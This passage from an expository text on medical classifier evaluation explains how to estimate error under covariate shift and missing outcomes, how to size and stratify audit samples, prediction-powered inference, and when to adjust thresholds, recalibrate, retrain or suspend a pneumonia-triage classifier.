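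Large weights make the answer less precise. By a standard approximation, the 1,370 weighted infected cases carry about as much information as 890 unweighted ones. If the old centre had tested only one in a hundred people without symptoms, seven infected people would have to stand for 350, and the information would shrink to that of about 145 unweighted cases. If it had tested none, there would be no cases without symptoms to weight. The method also depends on knowing why people were in the old data. Nobody can calculate the weights for the X-ray patients if the doctors didn't record their impressions of the patients' chests.

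A further complication is that the old data may lack diagnoses for some of the patients who *were* there, because a doctor ordered the decisive test only for some. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with both problems at once. They want to estimate a model's average error in a new hospital, using an old hospital where only some outcomes are known and a list of the new hospital's patients without any outcomes. They make four assumptions:

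- Among old patients with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is known does not depend on what it was.
- Patients with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both hospitals, which is covariate shift.
- Every kind of patient in the old hospital had some chance of a known outcome.
- The new hospital has no kind of patient that is absent, or almost absent, from the old one.

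Under these assumptions, the average error in the new hospital is

$$\text{average over old patients of}\quad \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \times \frac{D}{\pi(x)} \times L,$$

where $L$ is the model's error for a patient, $D$ is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if not, and $\pi(x)$ is the chance that it is known for a patient with features $x$. If a kind of patient is twice as common in the new hospital, and the old one tested a quarter of such patients, each known outcome gets a weight of $2 \times 4 = 8$.

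Weights like that can make an estimate unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore also train a model to predict the error from the features, average its predictions over the new patients, and use the weighted old cases only to correct the model's mistakes. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the weights and the model, so small errors in each add little bias.

They tested this on American intensive-care records, with one hospital as the old site and three with different patients as new ones. In the first experiment they simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answer. Their estimator had the least bias at all three new hospitals. Its total error was among the lowest, although at two of the hospitals a method that corrected only one of the two problems did about as well. In the second experiment they used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors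 ordered the test. They had no known answer to compare against, so this experiment can show only that the choice of method matters. For one marker of heart failure, the uncorrected estimate of the model's error was well below theirs at two of the hospitals.

When Ulichney and Coston let an unrecorded variable affect both who got a test and the outcome, every estimator they tried became increasingly biased. The same situation arises when a doctor orders an X-ray because of something she hears but doesn't record. The method also suits models that use routine records better than it suits image classifiers, because a patient who never had an X-ray has no image to calculate the weights from.

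### How large an audit has to be

For groups that the old rule excluded, and for selection on unrecorded signs, the deployer needs new diagnoses. An *audit sample* is a random sample of current cases whose true class someone establishes whatever the classifier's output. The required size depends on the change that the deployer wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.75, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, the number of confirmed positives in each period is

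$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.90-0.75)^2} \approx 97.$$

At a prevalence of 5%, finding 97 positives means diagnosing about 1,900 randomly chosen cases before the change and as many after it. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 would take about 680 positives, or nearly 14,000 cases, in each period. If the developers measured the old 90% precisely enough to treat it as known, detecting the larger fall takes only about 41 positives after the change, which reduces the audit to roughly 800 cases.

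Measuring the false-positive rate takes far fewer audited cases than measuring sensitivity, because most cases are negative. An audit of 300 cases at 5% prevalence contains only about 15 positives, but its 285 negatives are enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 10% to within about 3.5 percentage points. In the worked example of the test centre, the false-positive rate caused most of the error in the prevalence estimate. An audit too small to measure sensitivity well can therefore still correct most of that error.

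#### Choosing which cases to diagnose

Diagnosing mainly flagged cases finds positives with less work, because positives are common there, but it hardly improves the estimate of sensitivity. The uncertainty in that estimate comes from how many positives the classifier *missed*, and those are all among the unflagged cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which audited software that looks for faults in tests of AI agents, had a similar problem. Its researchers aimed for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts and a total of 100 verified positives. They struggled to find that many, and their estimates of sensitivity had wide intervals.

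Sampling by score works better. Suppose 10% of all cases score just below the threshold, and these near misses include four-fifths of the positives that the classifier fails to flag. The deployer could draw about half of the audit sample from low-scoring cases, a third from near misses and the rest from flagged cases, then weight each result by how many cases it represents. This would reduce the audit from 1,900 cases in each period to a little over 1,000.

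Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) study a general version of this design in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the cases into groups and, within each group, sample more heavily where the model's score suggests a mistake. On a small breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, random sampling would have needed about 65% more labels for the same precision. On a set of handwritten digits with very few errors, it would have needed nine times as many. They estimated the overall error rate, so these gains may not carry over to sensitivity. They also warn that the design can fail when the scores predict errors poorly.

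After a rule changes, nobody yet knows whether the classifier's scores are informative for the patients it newly receives. The classifier might give very low scores to patients with pneumonia whose only symptom is a cough. An audit that rarely selected low-scoring cases would then miss the worst errors, so every case should have a reasonable chance of selection.

Sampling by route focuses the audit on the patients the deployer knows least about. The emergency department already has good error rates for patients with low oxygen, and their flag rate has stayed the same, so the team can devote the whole audit to the 884 newcomers it expects each month. A random sample of 200 would include about 195 without pneumonia, enough to show whether the false-positive rate is nearer to 3% or to 15%, the two ends of the radiologists' range. Sensitivity takes longer to measure because only 24 of the newcomers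 each month have pneumonia. Collecting 97 cases would take four months even if the team followed up every newcomer. The predicted fall in overall sensitivity, from 85% to between 79% and 84%, is so small that the department may never confirm it statistically.

The undiagnosed cases can contribute too. In *prediction-powered inference*, a model predicts the diagnosis for every case, audited or not, and the deployer calculates

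$$\text{audit estimate} + \omega \times (\text{predicted value for all cases} - \text{predicted value for audited cases}).$$

The bracket corrects for an audit sample that happens to be easier or harder than the rest, and the data determine the multiplier $\omega$. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the idea to sensitivity, the false-positive rate and AUC. They prove that in large samples the estimate is at least as precise as one from the audit alone, even when the predictions are poor, though poor predictions add little precision. They also give versions that allow for covariate shift between audited and unaudited cases. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning the size of such a study.

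Every audit also has to follow up patients whom neither the classifier nor a doctor suspected. For pneumonia, a second radiologist's reading and a telephone call two weeks later might be enough. For cancer, doctors won't biopsy healthy-looking people at random, so the audit may need a year or more of follow-up.

### Choosing what to change

The possible responses solve different problems, and some are useless against the wrong one.

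| Problem | Response | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Too many false alarms or missed cases, but sick patients still get clearly higher scores | New threshold | A lower AUC |
| Scores rank patients well but state the wrong probabilities | Recalibration | The ranking |
| The same score means a different risk on different routes | Separate thresholds or probabilities by route | Badly recorded routes |
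| The classifier ranks newcomers badly or ignores information that has become useful | Retraining | Groups with few confirmed diagnoses |
| Error rates are unacceptable, or unknown where mistakes are dangerous | Suspension | Who does the work instead |

Changing the threshold is the quickest adjustment to introduce, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. In the two-score example of triage, filtering by a correlated upstream model raised the downstream false-positive rate from 16% to 46%. Raising the downstream threshold from 1 to about 1.8 brings the rate back to 16% but lowers sensitivity from 81% to roughly 52%. Before the filtering, sensitivity was 69% at the same false-positive rate, and it is lower now because the AUC is lower.

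Recalibration changes the stated probabilities. Under label shift, it adds the same number to every patient's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this leaves any error in a patient's original log-odds the same size, so it does not repair a badly calibrated classifier. The adjustment also requires the correct prevalence, which the test centre did not have. When selection has changed, it is safer to recalibrate against audited cases, separately for each route if there are enough cases.

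Under universal testing at the test centre, a flagged person has a 65% chance of being infected if they have symptoms and a 40% chance if they don't. A health service that asks people to isolate when they are more likely than not to be infected should therefore ask only the flagged people with symptoms to isolate, and perhaps offer the others a confirmatory test. Asiaee and Aryan also set separate thresholds for different groups, but they do so to make flag rates equal. Equal flag rates would be a strange aim at a test centre, since people with symptoms are infected more often.

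Using a separate threshold for each route makes gaming a problem again. Once patients or staff learn that one route has a more sensitive threshold, they have a reason to say the patient came through it.

Of these responses, only retraining can teach the classifier something. For example, a classifier that learned to ignore coughs under an old symptom rule needs new cases to learn from. An audit with 97 positives may be large enough to measure a failure but far too small to train a replacement. In the meantime, developers can retrain on old data without the inputs that have become unreliable. Singh and colleagues did this in their simulated flu example by dropping temperature and keeping age group and exposure to the virus. As the measurement of temperature changed more between sites, the ordinary model became less accurate, while the reduced model's accuracy stayed steady. The reduced model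 loses whatever a good temperature reading would have added. If the classifier's flags determine who goes on to a second model, retraining the classifier also changes the second model's selection rule.

The team can suspend the classifier for some patients and keep it for others. In the emergency department, it has no reason to switch the classifier off for people with low oxygen, whose cases look the same as they did in February. It knows much less about patients with only a cough. It expects about 510 of them a month, ten with pneumonia, and by the radiologists' more pessimistic estimate the classifier would miss six of those ten. Until the audit has collected enough confirmed cases, a radiologist could promptly read all of these patients' images, about 17 a day, whether or not the classifier flags them.
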